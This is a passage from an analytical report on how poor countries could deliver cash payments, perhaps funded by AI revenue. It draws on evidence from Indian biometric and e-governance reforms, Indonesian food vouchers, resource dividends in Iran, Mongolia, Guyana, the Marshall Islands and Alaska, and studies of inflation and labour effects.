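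Even with digital technology, the state can also fail to identify recipients correctly. India's national auditor, the CAG, found duplicate beneficiaries and double pension payments in Rajasthan, where officials had not linked every pension to a unique number.

### Fingerprint cards in Andhra Pradesh

The best evidence that a better payment system can help poor people comes from Andhra Pradesh, a southern state that issued its own fingerprint cards before Aadhaar was ready. It used them to pay pensions and wages from a national jobs programme that guaranteed each rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year.

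Under the old system, wages went from the state to the district, then to the subdistrict, then to a post office where workers collected them. Many workers couldn't read and left their passbooks with the official who ran the worksite. If a worker had earned 100 rupees, the official could report 150, pay him 90 and keep 60.

Under the new system, the state sent the money to a bank, whose contractor hired someone in each village, usually a woman, to pay it out. A worker put his card into her device and scanned a finger. She gave him his wages and a printed receipt only if the scan matched the fingerprint on the card, so the official could no longer collect the money without him.

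For *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) worked with the state to randomly choose which subdistricts would get the system first. The 112 subdistricts in the first group started about two years before the 45 in the comparison group, and the two groups together had about 19 million people. When they surveyed about 8,000 households in 2012, only half of the payments in the first group were going to people with cards, so the results are for a half-finished system.

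Workers in these subdistricts still got their wages 6 to 10 days sooner than the usual 34-day wait. Their weekly earnings from the programme rose by 24 percent, although the government spent about the same amount in both groups. More households also got work. Officials had often claimed wages for people who had neither worked nor been paid, and the cards seem to have made it easier to give those people real jobs.

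Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that leakage in the jobs programme fell from about 31 to 18 percent of wages. This estimate is imprecise because many households had several job cards, and the researchers could only correct for that with district averages. The rise in earnings is better established. Leakage from pensions was already low and fell by almost half. The banks charged a 2 percent commission, which came to about $4 million a year for the jobs programme in the study area, while the estimated reduction in theft was $38.5 million.

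The village agents seem to have sped up payments, and the cards seem to have reduced leakage. In villages that had switched to the new system, people without cards got their wages as quickly as people with them, but leakage fell only among those with cards. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main results because the state didn't hand out cards at random. The economist Reetika Khera argues in IndiaSpend's *India Needs Banks In Underserved Areas, Not Aadhaar* that direct payments depend on banks reaching more places and don't require biometric identity. The results from Andhra Pradesh support her on speed but not on leakage.

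The state never made the cards compulsory. If a woman had no card or the device couldn't read her fingerprint, the agent paid her anyway and recorded it on paper. This left a loophole for claims in the names of "ghosts", people on the job lists who didn't exist, and their number hardly fell. Muralidharan and colleagues at first considered the loophole a design flaw, but came to think it was why the system didn't cut off people who were entitled to payment.

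### Stricter checks in Jharkhand

Jharkhand imposed stricter rules on subsidised food. From 2016, it installed fingerprint machines in ration shops and required households to link an Aadhaar number to their ration card and scan a finger to buy grain. The three researchers who had studied Andhra Pradesh also studied this change, which they describe in Ideas for India. The state let them randomise which of 132 subdistricts got the new rules first, in an area with about 15 million recipients.

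The machines alone did not reduce leakage. Ghost beneficiaries were rare in Jharkhand, and shopkeepers mostly cheated by giving real customers less than they were due. Fingerprint checks can't detect this, because they confirm only that a customer came to the shop, not whether she left with 25 kilos of rice or 22. Households that had never linked an Aadhaar number, almost a quarter of the total, received about 10 percent less food.

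In 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Suppose a shop had received 100 sacks a month, sold 80 to cardholders and diverted 20 to the black market. After five months, the records would show 100 unsold sacks, so the state might send no grain the next month. The shop would have nothing to sell, and its customers would go without.

Leakage fell sharply, but between a fifth and a third of the grain the state saved would otherwise have reached legitimate recipients. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. It attributes these losses more to how the state managed the transition than to the technology. That seems fair, since the state could have written off the missing stock and started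 counting from zero.

The state also cancelled ration cards. In March 2017 its top civil servant ordered the cancellation of every card not linked to Aadhaar, according to The Wire. When the researchers traced a sample of cancelled cards, about nine in ten belonged to real households, though some of those households may have been ineligible for other reasons. That September an 11-year-old girl died after her family's card was cancelled. Her mother said she had starved, while officials said she had malaria.

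Both states used fingerprints to check identity, but when a check failed, Andhra Pradesh still paid people, while many people in Jharkhand went without food. Andhra Pradesh also kept its budget the same, so the money that officials could no longer steal went to workers. Jharkhand cut the supply of grain, and shopkeepers could pass part of the cut on to their customers. Andhra Pradesh hired new people to make payments, while Jharkhand put its machines in the shops that had been cheating people.

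### Releasing money only for named workers in Bihar

Money can also disappear before it reaches a recipient. In Bihar, one of India's poorest states, village councils received advances to pay workers in the jobs programme. When a council ran out, it certified that it had spent the money and asked for more, without saying who had worked. Two levels of officials had to approve the request, which gave them a chance to demand a share. The workers' names often reached the public database months later. By then, an auditor visiting the village might find that the workers had moved away or forgotten the work.

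From September 2012, the state tried a different method in 69 subdistricts, or "blocks", chosen at random from 195. Instead of receiving an advance for wages, a village council in these blocks entered each worker's name and pay in a database, which automatically released that amount to the council's account. The way money moved from that account to the worker did not change.

*E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) found that programme spending fell by 24 percent over seven months under the new system. Because this could have meant either less theft or less work, the researchers surveyed 9,670 households. The number of days people worked had not fallen and may have risen, although few of the households had worked in the programme. The researchers also matched names in the programme's database with a census of 34 million people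 and found about 5 percent fewer fake names in the blocks with the new system. Local officials' declared wealth was also lower in those blocks.

These measures have weaknesses. Officials reported their own wealth, and a 5 percent drop in ghosts can't by itself explain a 24 percent drop in spending. One of the researchers had also helped design the reform while running the state's rural development department. But the measures come from different sources and all suggest less theft.

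The new system didn't make workers' households noticeably better off, and it delayed their wages. Payment took an average of 70 days in the first months under the old system and 46 days longer under the new one. Many village officials had no computer or didn't know how to use the database, so they travelled to a block office and saved up their entries to avoid extra trips. Under the old system, councils received an advance and could pay workers before the paperwork was finished. The new system removed the advance, so workers had to wait whenever an official was slow.

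Officials lobbied against the reform, and Bihar stopped it after seven months. They could cite lower spending and delayed wage payments as evidence that it was ruining the programme, and the household survey needed to answer them wasn't finished. Andhra Pradesh nearly scrapped its cards in 2013 for a similar reason. Its politicians heard far more complaints from officials who were losing money than praise from workers, 90 percent of whom preferred the cards.

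The national government later adopted a version of Bihar's system. As districts switched to it between 2012 and 2015, spending on wages fell by 19 percent and stayed lower for several years. Banerjee and colleagues had less data for this period, so it is less certain that workers lost nothing.

### How much has India saved?

In October 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said direct benefit transfer had saved about 5 trillion rupees, or more than $50 billion, according to Business Today's *₹5 lakh crore saved, ₹4 lakh crore transferred* (2026). That is about a tenth of the 53 trillion rupees the system has paid out, according to Eastern Mirror's *INR 53 lakh cr transferred to govt. beneficiaries*.

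The official total has grown quickly. It was 2.21 trillion rupees in March 2021 and rose by 0.64 trillion in each of the next two years, according to *Spurious Claims of Giant Fiscal Savings; Grim Realities* by RUPE, an Indian research group that disputes the figures. IANS's *'Direct Benefit Transfer' transforms welfare delivery* (2026) reported that the finance ministry gave a total of 4.31 trillion in June 2026. Sahu's *DBT helped save ₹4.3L cr between FY15 and FY24* (2025) shows that this figure covers the fiscal years from 2015 to 2024, so it was already two years out of date.

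Each ministry estimates its own savings. In a reply to parliament published by UIDAI, the agency that issues Aadhaar numbers, the government said that ministries had removed names because they were "fake" or "duplicate", or for "other reasons". The other reasons could include death, moving away or failing to link an Aadhaar number in time.

The calculation for cooking gas shows how this can inflate the total. The government used to sell gas cylinders at a subsidised price, and in 2014 and 2015 it switched to charging the full price and paying the subsidy into people's accounts. In a press release quoted by IISD, it reported 33.4 million blocked accounts that were duplicate, fake or inactive. It assumed that each would have claimed subsidies on all 12 cylinders allowed per year. The release gives an average subsidy of 336 rupees, but its total matches 366, so the first figure is probably a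 misprint:

33.4 million accounts × 12 cylinders × 366 rupees ≈ 147 billion rupees a year.

But blocking an inactive account saves nothing, because it claims no subsidy, and an ordinary household uses far fewer than 12 cylinders a year. The Wire reports that government auditors examined a drop of 233 billion rupees in the gas subsidy over a slightly later period. They attributed less than 18 billion to people buying fewer subsidised cylinders and nearly all the rest to cheaper oil.

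The government's own table, DBT Bharat's *Estimated Benefits/ Gains from DBT and Other Governance Reforms*, puts savings on cooking gas at 740 billion rupees by March 2025. This includes savings from 11.6 million people who gave up the subsidy voluntarily after Modi asked better-off families to do so. Those savings were real, but they came from an appeal to generosity, not from catching fraud.

Food rations account for even more, at 53 percent of the 3.48 trillion rupees in savings that the BlueKraft Digital Foundation estimated and the government publicised in PIB's *India's DBT* (2025). More than half of the estimated savings from "direct benefit transfer" therefore came from a programme that gives most recipients grain rather than money. The Wire reports that the government counted 27.5 million deleted ration cards as duplicate or fake. Jharkhand's cancelled cards show how unreliable that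 label can be, though other states may have been more careful.

Khera and RUPE both object that nobody measured the number of fake beneficiaries before the government began deleting them. Without that number, the government can't tell how many of the beneficiaries it removed were fake. If it wrongly removes the widow in Jharkhand, it can still add the 12,000 rupees a year it no longer pays her to its total savings.

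Some of the savings are surely real. Leakage fell by 13 percentage points in Andhra Pradesh's jobs programme, so a saving of a tenth of all payments isn't absurd. But the benefit in Andhra Pradesh went to workers, and the treasury saved nothing. The fall in wage spending after the national reform is better evidence that the treasury saved money, but it covers only one programme.

### The payments of 2020

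During the pandemic, India quickly paid people who hadn't applied for aid. On 26 March 2020, two days after Modi announced a national lockdown, the government promised 500 rupees a month for three months to every woman with a Jan Dhan account. Banks began crediting the money on 3 April. By the end of the month, about 200 million women had received the first payment, while many Philippine local governments were still collecting paper forms.

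The government could move so quickly because it used the type of bank account people had as a stand-in for poverty, rather than trying to find out who was poor. Rohini Pande and other researchers at Yale estimated that more than half of India's poor women had no Jan Dhan account and so would miss the payments, while many women with one weren't poor. A payment to every adult would avoid part of this problem, because the government could use any account a person had.

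Government figures also showed that by early June, women had withdrawn money from only 44 percent of the accounts that received the first payment. Some may have been saving it. Others couldn't travel to a bank during the lockdown or didn't know that the money had arrived. The payments totaled only about $20, and a woman might have had to spend some of that traveling to collect it.

### Indonesia's switch from rice to vouchers

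Indonesia has shown that a country can get many of the same benefits without using fingerprints. In 2018 the government began giving families a monthly credit on a bank card, which they could spend on rice and eggs at local shops. The card replaced the subsidised rice that village leaders had handed out. The government chose at random which of 105 districts would switch first.

Eligible families in those districts received 46 percent more assistance, although the vouchers were worth about as much as the rice they replaced. *Electronic Food Vouchers*, by Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, reports that poverty fell by 20 percent among the poorest 15 percent of households. A village leader can divide a sack of rice among twenty families much more easily than a credit on one family's card.

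Vouchers make the list more important. Under the old system, a poor family missing from the list might still get a few kilos from a sympathetic leader, but with vouchers it gets nothing unless it can get onto the list. A government that improves its payments before its list may therefore help most poor families while hurting those the list leaves out.

The banks also had to find people to run the payment points, with a target of at least two agents in every village. *Financial Spillover Effects from Electronic Government Transfers* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that recipients could collect their benefits through the agents, but that there was no detectable spillover into wider use of financial services. A government that wants agents in remote villages may have to keep paying for them, because ordinary banking business may not support them.

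### What a poorer state could copy

India's system took years to build. Andhra Pradesh started its card project in 2006 and needed about four years to get it working reliably in some districts. The national government issued the first Aadhaar number in 2010 and had issued over 850 million by June 2015. The share of Indian adults with an account rose from 35 percent in 2011 to 80 percent in 2017. That growth was fast, but India had plenty of software engineers and large state-owned banks that it could order to open accounts.

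Most low-income countries are in sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank's 2025 Global Findex survey found that 58 percent of adults there had an account in 2024, up from 49 percent in 2021 but below India's 89 percent. The regional average includes richer countries such as South Africa, so many of the poorest states are further behind. Governments that paid only people with accounts would miss about two in five adults across the region, mostly people who are poorer and more rural than the rest.

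These countries could use mobile money instead of copying India's banks. About 40 percent of adults in the region have a mobile-money account, and in many villages the shopkeepers who sell phone credit already pay out cash. Togo made its pandemic payments this way. A state without mobile money or shopkeepers who pay out cash would have to set these up first.

A state without a universal identity number also has more trouble stopping people from registering twice. For a small equal payment, it may be better to tolerate some double registration. If 5 percent of recipients claim twice, the programme costs about 5 percent more. If a strict identity check stops all of them but also cuts off 5 percent of entitled people, the state saves about a tenth of its spending, but half of that saving is money it owed to people. Larger payments would attract more fraud, so they would need better checks.

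Small payments create a different problem, because the commission may be too small to support the agent who hands them out. At the 2 percent commission that Andhra Pradesh paid, giving 1,000 villagers $1 a month would generate $20 a month for the bank, its contractor and the agent to share. Giving them $10 a month each would generate $200, which might be enough to keep an agent in business. The government could instead pay $12 once a year so that recipients make fewer trips, but the agent would then need up to $12,000 in cash in the village at once.

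## Earlier windfalls: whether payments lasted and kept their value

In December 2010, Iran began paying almost everyone in the country through bank accounts, which India could not have done at the time. Within about five years, inflation had wiped out most of the payment's value. A government can have the money, the list of recipients and the payment system and still fail to meet the fifth condition, that payments last and keep their value. The best guide to how payments from AI might fare is the experience of governments that have shared out sudden wealth from oil, mines or a treaty with a richer country.

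### Income that residents don't pay

Economists use the word "rent" for income that a state receives without taxing its residents' work or spending. Oil royalties are the usual example, but foreign aid also counts. So would dividends from a foreign AI fund, or a tax on a foreign AI company's profits if the company didn't pass it on to local customers. VAT on AI subscriptions isn't rent, because residents like the translator in Nairobi pay it.

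Rent from AI would probably be less secure than rent from oil. An oil company has to drill where the oil is, so the government can threaten to cancel its licence, whereas a foreign fund can stop paying AI rent and lose little except goodwill.

Many political scientists think that living on rent makes governments worse. Applied to cash payments, their argument goes like this:

1. A government with enough rent doesn't need to tax its people much.
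2. People who pay little tax care less about how the government spends its money, and they have no tax to withhold if they object.
3. The government can therefore ignore them more safely.
4. If it pays them a share of the rent, it can stop whenever it would rather spend the money on something else.

The first premise fits the low tax collection of many resource-rich countries, but it is less certain for aid. *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability* (2020) cites recent evidence that aid may not reduce taxation, and adds that theory does not clearly predict whether people should watch aid and oil money equally closely.

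Experiments on the second premise have had conflicting results. Laura Paler found that people in an Indonesian district were more willing to monitor the local government when they thought of its money as their taxes than as a windfall. Telling them how the district spent the money narrowed the difference. But de la Cuesta and colleagues found that people in Ghana and Uganda demanded as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes.

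The argument has better support in evidence on what governments do with the money, which matters more than what people say in an experiment. In a study of the Brazilian loan programme for municipal tax offices, Gadenne found that towns improved their school facilities when they collected more tax, but not when they received extra federal grants. Devarajan and colleagues found that countries with higher taxes also tend to have more accountable governments, though this could be because people are more willing to pay taxes to a government they trust.

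Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth doesn't follow. Someone who gets $45 a month will notice if the payments stop, whether or not she pays taxes, and she may be angrier about losing them than about a badly built road.

### Iran: a fixed sum and rising prices

Iran's government had long sold fuel and bread far below world prices. The Economic Research Forum (2015), a research network based in Cairo, put the energy subsidy at more than $70 billion a year, or over $900 for each of about 75 million Iranians. Most of it went to people who used a lot of fuel.

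On 19 December 2010, Iran's government ended the subsidies and replaced them with about $45 a month per person, according to Brookings' *Iran*. Energy prices rose to between 1.6 and 9 times their old level. The government had already deposited the first payment in people's accounts and unlocked it when prices rose, so families had the money before they faced higher fuel bills. The payments equaled more than a quarter of median income. Two months later, a small crowd protested in Tehran because their applications for the money had gone missing.

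The poor gained a great deal at first. Economic Research Forum's *The Wrecking Force of Inflation* (2018) cites studies that found the reform directly cut the poverty rate from 22.5 to 10.6 percent. Yet *Cash instead of subsidy* estimates that households' real consumption fell by 7 to 9 percent overall. Both can be true because everyone received the same payment, though some had benefited more than others from the subsidy it replaced. If the payment was $45 a month, someone for whom cheap fuel had been worth $20 gained $25 from the switch, while someone for whom it had been worth $100 lost $55.

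The government set the payment at 455,000 rials a month and did not raise it. Prices rose by more than 20 percent a year on average over the next five years. At 22 percent a year, a fixed payment buys 37 percent as much after five years. In 2022, the government cut another set of subsidies and introduced a new payment several times larger. By then, 455,000 rials was worth less than $2 on the open market.

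International sanctions and the collapse of the currency in 2012 caused much of this inflation, and the payments were a lesser cause. The higher fuel prices never brought in enough to cover what the government had promised, so it filled part of the gap by borrowing from the central bank. It then held fuel prices steady while other prices rose, so its fuel revenue also shrank in real terms. The economist Djavad Salehi-Isfahani concludes in *Iran’s Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* that such payments must finance themselves rather than depend on the general budget.

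### Mongolia: spending the mines before they opened

Mongolia began linking payments to mining revenue in 2007, when it raised a yearly benefit from about $31 to $116 per child, according to ILO's *Mongolia*. Before the 2008 election, the two main parties tried to outbid each other with promises of cash for every citizen. The new government set up a Human Development Fund in 2009 and started paying everyone in 2010. By 2011 each person was getting 21,000 tugriks a month, or about $17.

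The country's largest copper mine, Oyu Tolgoi, had not yet opened. Brookings' *Mongolia's quest to balance human development in its booming mineral-based economy* explains that the state budget had to pay the promised amount in tugriks whether or not the fund had earned the money. The government therefore borrowed against future mining revenue. A state coal company, for example, took payment in advance from a Chinese customer.

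The universal payments ended in 2012, about two and a half years after they began. The fund left debts of 1.071 trillion tugriks, which its successor finished repaying only in 2019, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia’s Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*. The debt equaled about 18 months of payments at the 2011 rate to the country's roughly 2.8 million people. The successor was supposed to save mining revenue for future generations, but it spent its first years repaying this debt.

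Yeung and Howes (2015), in *Resources to cash*, call Mongolia a cautionary tale. The payments had won votes, but the public came to see them as wasteful and unaffordable. Yeung and Howes also point out that giving away cash is easier than building a railway, so it is easier to overspend on cash payments.

Mongolia's narrower benefit, paid for children, lasted better than its universal payments, and the country went back to it after those ended. During a financial crisis in 2017, Mongolia agreed with the IMF to restrict the benefit to the poorest, but by 2019 it was again paying 20,000 tugriks a month for every child.

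### Guyana: grants around elections

Guyana, a South American country of nearly 800,000 people, has produced oil since December 2019. In October 2024, the year before an election, President Irfaan Ali promised a one-off payment of nearly $1,000 to each of the country's estimated 264,000 households (ABC News, *Awash in oil money, Guyana promises cash, free tuition and other perks*).

About a week later he changed the plan to 100,000 Guyanese dollars, or about $500, for each adult citizen. The government said this would avoid conflicts and administrative problems (Guyana High Commission in South Africa, *$100,000 cash grant to every citizen above 18 years of age*). A household is much harder to define than an adult. If two brothers and their wives share a house, officials must decide whether they are one household or two, and which of them gets the cheque.

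More than 600,000 people received the first grant. In December 2025, Ali announced another, which he had promised during that year's election campaign (Ocean Energy Resources, *President Ali announces GY$100,000 cash grant for adult Guyanese*, 2025). This time the government paid only into bank accounts. It could pay almost 50,000 of its own employees within a day because it already had their account details. Everyone else had to be in Guyana to register and open an account if they didn't have one, according to the Department of Public Information's *Almost 50,000 Central Government employees to receive National $100,000 Cash Grant*.

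Guyana can afford this for now. Each round costs about 60 billion Guyanese dollars, and the government took 512 billion from its oil fund in 2025, more than it raised from income, consumption and trade taxes together. But the fund held only $3.25 billion at the end of 2025, and the government can withdraw an estimated $2.37 billion in 2026, according to PwC's *Guyana National Budget Insights 2026* (2026). If oil income stopped, withdrawals of that size would empty the fund in less than a year and a half.

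Guyana has no formula that sets when citizens will get the next grant or how large it will be. This fits the rentier argument, under which we would expect such payments when the government wants support. But that argument gives too little weight to elections, because voters who can remove a president have some bargaining power.

### The Marshall Islands: a basic income paid for by a treaty

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country with about 43,000 citizens, launched a national basic income in November 2025. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States financed under a treaty giving it military access to the islands. This program is the closest existing case to a poor country paying its people with AI money from abroad.

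President Hilda Heine had promised the scheme by October 2024, but it started about a year late. The first payment was $201.92 for every citizen living in the country, including children. *Marshall Islands abuzz over universal basic income program* (Johnson) reports that 33,119 people had enrolled by the end of September. About 60 percent of the first payments went directly into bank accounts, and the rest went out as cheques. The government also offers a digital currency for people on remote atolls without banks, but in *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* (Evans, 2026), a recipient in the capital said he knew of nobody who used it.

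By March the payment had fallen to about $160 because more people had signed up. The trust fund provides about $6.6 million each quarter, according to the Marianas Business Journal. That is $200 each for 33,000 people, but only about $160 each for 41,000. As food and fuel prices rose sharply, Heine obtained $3.2 million from the World Bank to raise the next two payments, according to Johnson's *Enra bump up*.

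This rule keeps the scheme from running up the kind of debts Mongolia's did, but it passes the risk to recipients. Evans reports that the government had promised $800 a year. Paying that to 40,000 people would cost $32 million, while the trust fund's quarterly contributions total $26.4 million.

The United States has a long-term reason to keep paying the Marshall Islands because it tests missiles at Kwajalein, one of the country's atolls. That may be a firmer basis for payments than charity, but few poor countries have anything similar to offer an AI company or its home government.

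### Alaska's fund

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982, and Yelizarova takes it as the model for her global one. In 1976 the state's voters amended its constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil revenues into a permanent fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The fund invests around the world, so its earnings depend more on stock markets than on Alaska's oil wells.

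Nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and plans to stay can claim the dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. A state law sets a formula for the amount, but when oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. The legislature now argues over the amount every year and has often paid less than the formula requires. The payments, set by ordinary law, have been much less secure than the savings, which the constitution protects.

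When Alaska's government asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, 83 percent voted no, and politicians mostly left the dividend alone for the next 17 years. Alaska has no state income tax, so people can evidently defend a payment without being taxpayers, at least in a rich democracy with independent courts. This counts against the rentier argument, under which Alaskans should have little hold on their government.

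### What separated the payments that lasted

| Place | Source of the money | Sum per person | What sets the sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Higher fuel and bread prices | About $45 a month at first | A fixed number of rials | Continued for years but lost most of its value |
| Mongolia | Mining revenue and loans against it | About $17 a month by 2011 | A fixed number of tugriks | Ended in 2012 and left large debts |
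| Guyana | Oil | About $500 per adult each time | The president and the yearly budget | Two rounds, with no commitment to more |
| Marshall Islands | A trust fund financed by the United States | About $160 to $200 a quarter | A roughly fixed total, shared equally | Running since November 2025 |
| Alaska | Investments bought with oil revenue | $1,000 in 2025 | The legislature, despite a formula | Paid every year since 1982 |

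Alaska differs from Iran and Mongolia in several ways, so five cases can't establish which difference mattered most. Its wealth and courts may have mattered more than the design of its fund. Still, the sequence of events in Mongolia leaves little doubt that spending revenue before it arrived brought down the payments. A government that saved the revenue and paid out only the earnings could not have made that mistake. The OECD similarly advises countries to set up a fund that smooths swings in revenue before considering direct payments.

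But a fund built from savings pays very little at first. If a country saved $10 per person every year and spent 4 percent of the fund each year, each person would get 40 cents after one year and, ignoring investment growth, about $4 a year after ten. A government facing hungry voters will find it hard to wait. Someone else could provide the capital at the start, as the United States did for the Marshall Islands. A company could do the same by giving shares to the fund.

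Whether payments keep their value also depends on how the government sets them, particularly if the money arrives in dollars. Suppose a foreign AI fund sends a country $10 per person a year when a dollar buys 100 units of the local currency, and the government promises everyone 1,000 units. If the currency then loses half its value, each payment costs the government only $5, and it can keep the other $5 without announcing a cut. If it had instead promised each person an equal share of the dollars, each would get 2,000 units, which would buy about the same amount of imported food as before.

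People promised a share of the dollars may still get less if the dollars stop coming or the population grows. But such a promise removes the government's reason to welcome inflation, and it can't create debts like those of Mongolia's fund.

### Paying rent out and taxing it back

The Center for Global Development's "oil-to-cash" proposal addresses the rentier argument. The government would pay its resource revenue to all citizens as a regular, equal dividend. It would tax part of the dividend to fund public services, at first by withholding the tax and later by having people pay it themselves.

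If the government pays out $100 of revenue per person and taxes back $30, it ends up with the same $30 as if it had paid everyone $70. Supporters expect people to care more about the $30 once they think of it as their own. They also hope the list of recipients and the payment system will help the government build a broader tax system.

No country has tried the full oil-to-cash scheme, which pays resource revenue to citizens and then taxes some of it back. Mongolia paid the money out but didn't tax it. Alaskans owe income tax on their dividends, but they pay it to the federal government, which doesn't run the fund. The case for oil-to-cash therefore rests on indirect evidence, such as the better schools in Brazilian towns that raised their own taxes.

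Paler's experiment suggests an alternative. If people monitor the government because they know how much money it has, it could send each of them $70 with a message saying that it kept $30 and what it spent that $30 on. The message would cost almost nothing, but whether it would work as well as a tax is unclear.

The IMF (2014) objects that paying money out and then taking some of it back wastes resources, and that supporters merely assume better accountability would make up for the loss. It adds that cutting taxes would probably be a more efficient way to keep rent out of politicians' hands. The case for tax cuts is weaker in a country where only the richest fifth of workers pay income tax, because most poor people would gain nothing from an income tax cut.

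The hope that dividends would help build a tax system also seems exaggerated. Withholding $30 from each one would give the government a useful list of names and account numbers, but no record of what people earn, such as a street vendor's sales. Vendors might also stay off the list if they expected it to lead to a tax bill.

Political feasibility, the subject of a paper by Gillies, is another problem. A ruler who stays in power by handing out oil money has the least reason to give up control of it, so oil-to-cash is least likely where it would do the most good. AI money from abroad may face less political resistance, because no official controls it yet and a foreign fund could make equal payments to citizens a condition of sending it.

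### Does extra cash buy more, or only raise prices?

Allen and Gentilini (2025), in *Cash Transfers and Inflation*, reviewed 12 studies from developing countries and found that the prices of most goods hardly change when people receive cash, because shopkeepers can easily order more. People can then use the money to eat better. Prices rise when a programme adds a lot to local demand for something that is difficult to supply, such as fresh eggs in a remote village. If shops could get no more of anything, prices would rise until people could buy only what they could afford before the payments.

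The trial of GiveDirectly's payments in western Kenya is the most thorough test. The researchers randomly chose two-thirds of villages in some areas and one-third in others to get money. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof got the payment, about a third of households. This design let the researchers measure the effects on neighbours as well as recipients.

Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more, about the same increase as among recipients. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, explain that recipients spent most of the money locally, which raised the earnings of people who worked in nearby businesses. By their estimate, 76 cents of each dollar went on goods and services produced in the area. If the people who earned those 76 cents spent 76 percent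 of them locally in turn, and so on, the total would be

0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2.

The directly measured gain of $2.50 per dollar is a little lower and imprecise enough that the true figure could be below $1.

Local businesses seem to have met the extra demand because they had time to spare. Those outside farming averaged 1.9 customers an hour and usually had no staff besides the owner, so they could serve another customer at little extra cost. Several of the researchers later raised their estimate of the price rise from 0.1 to 1.3 percent, after allowing for increases that had spread to the comparison villages. The new estimate is still small for payments this large. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, but other studies in the review also found small effects on average.

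The Philippine conditional cash transfer, 4Ps, had a much worse side effect in some villages. Where more than 65 percent of households qualified, the price of eggs rose by 6 percent, while the prices of rice and sugar, which traders can store and move, did not rise. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) found that stunting among children whose families didn't get the money rose by 11 percentage points, or about a third. The effect was still there two and a half years after the programme began.

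An 11-point rise in stunting seems a lot for a 6 percent rise in egg prices, so eggs may not be the whole explanation. Other fresh foods also became more expensive in some markets. Even if the true effect is half as large, it is a serious argument for paying everyone in villages where most people are poor. A family that the proxy-means test wrongly rejects misses the payment and also has to compete for food with neighbours who got one.

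Conditions on cash transfers can also raise particular prices. Indonesia's PKH required mothers to give birth with a midwife or doctor present, and midwives raised their fees by about 10 percent, according to a 2016 study by Triyana that Allen and Gentilini review. The supply of midwives can't grow as quickly as the payments because training them takes years.

The village trials don't show what would happen if a whole country received money at once. The Kenyan payments came to less than 0.1 percent of the national economy, so shopkeepers could restock from elsewhere in Kenya. Allen and Gentilini cite a study implying that Brazil's nationwide pandemic payments, worth about 12 percent of national income, raised inflation by less than 0.2 percentage points. Many Brazilian businesses were short of customers at the time, so the same payments might have raised prices more in a boom. In Alaska,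 the yearly dividend caused no statistically significant rise in prices between 1982 and 2015.

Whether payments keep their value depends partly on where the money comes from. When Iran's government borrowed from its central bank to cover the payments, it added money without adding anything to buy. Dollars from abroad can pay for imports, which limits the rise in prices. But a large inflow of dollars also strengthens the local currency, which hurts exporters. Economists call this Dutch disease. A call centre in Manila, for example, earns dollars and pays its staff in pesos. If the peso rose by 10 percent against the dollar, the call centre's wage bill in dollars would also rise by 10 percent, while it was trying to compete with AI.

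### Whether people work less

*Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combines the results of 115 studies of 72 programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries. For a payment of typical size, the share of people working rose by 3.4 percentage points. This estimate uses only 17 results, and two unusually high ones from a programme in Nigeria account for part of the increase. Weekly hours worked rose by 0.3, too little to distinguish from zero. The studies therefore give good reason to doubt that cash makes poor people work less, but only weak evidence that it makes them work more.

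Poor people might work more after receiving cash because they can then afford a bus fare to a job or stock for a stall. That would also explain why the benefits of regular payments seem to grow. In programmes still running, $100 a month raised household consumption by about $60 a month in the first year and a half and by about $100 later, apparently because families had invested some of the early money.

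Most of these studies measured results within four years, and people might behave differently if they expected a payment for life. The best evidence on this comes from Alaska. Economists who compared Alaska with similar states found that the dividend left the share of people with jobs unchanged, though slightly more of them worked part-time. But the dividend is only $1,000 or $2,000 a year, which few Alaskans could live on. Iran's payments were far larger relative to incomes, and there was no clear sign that people worked less in the first two years, before inflation had reduced the payments' value.

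Cash may change the kind of work people do more than the amount. In the studies that measured it, the share of people in wage jobs fell by about 12 percentage points, while the share working for themselves or their families rose by about 15. Both figures are imprecise, but if they are roughly right, a payment could make a weak tax system weaker. A shop assistant who uses the money to open her own stall may earn more than before, but she no longer has an employer who could report her income to the tax authority.

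## What could be paid per person: a worked budget

A government that knows how much money it has and how many people it wants to pay can work out the payment with one formula:

b = (R − A − L) / N

Here b is the yearly payment per recipient, R is the money raised in a year, A is the cost of administration, L is leakage and N is the number of recipients.

In the sums below, administration takes 5 percent of the money and leakage takes 15 percent, so a government that raises R and pays N people can give each of them b = 0.8R/N. With $100 million and 10 million people, each gets $8. The 15 percent is a little below the 18 percent leakage measured in Andhra Pradesh's jobs programme after the state brought in fingerprint cards. A country with few banks or mobile-money agents could easily lose more.

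These sums are an illustration, not a forecast. No government or company has promised any of the payments, and some of the inputs are rough.

### Five countries

Malawi stands in here for the low-income countries. The figures are rounded, mostly for 2025 or 2026, and use recent exchange rates.

| | Indonesia | Philippines | India | Kenya | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 285 million | 115 million | 1.47 billion | 57 million | 22 million |
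| GDP | $1.44 trillion | $500 billion | $3.9 trillion | $136 billion | $13 billion |
| GDP per person | $5,050 | $4,350 | $2,650 | $2,400 | $590 |
| Tax revenue, share of GDP | 9% | 15% | 18% | 15% | 13% |
| Social assistance, share of GDP | 0.3% | 0.4% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
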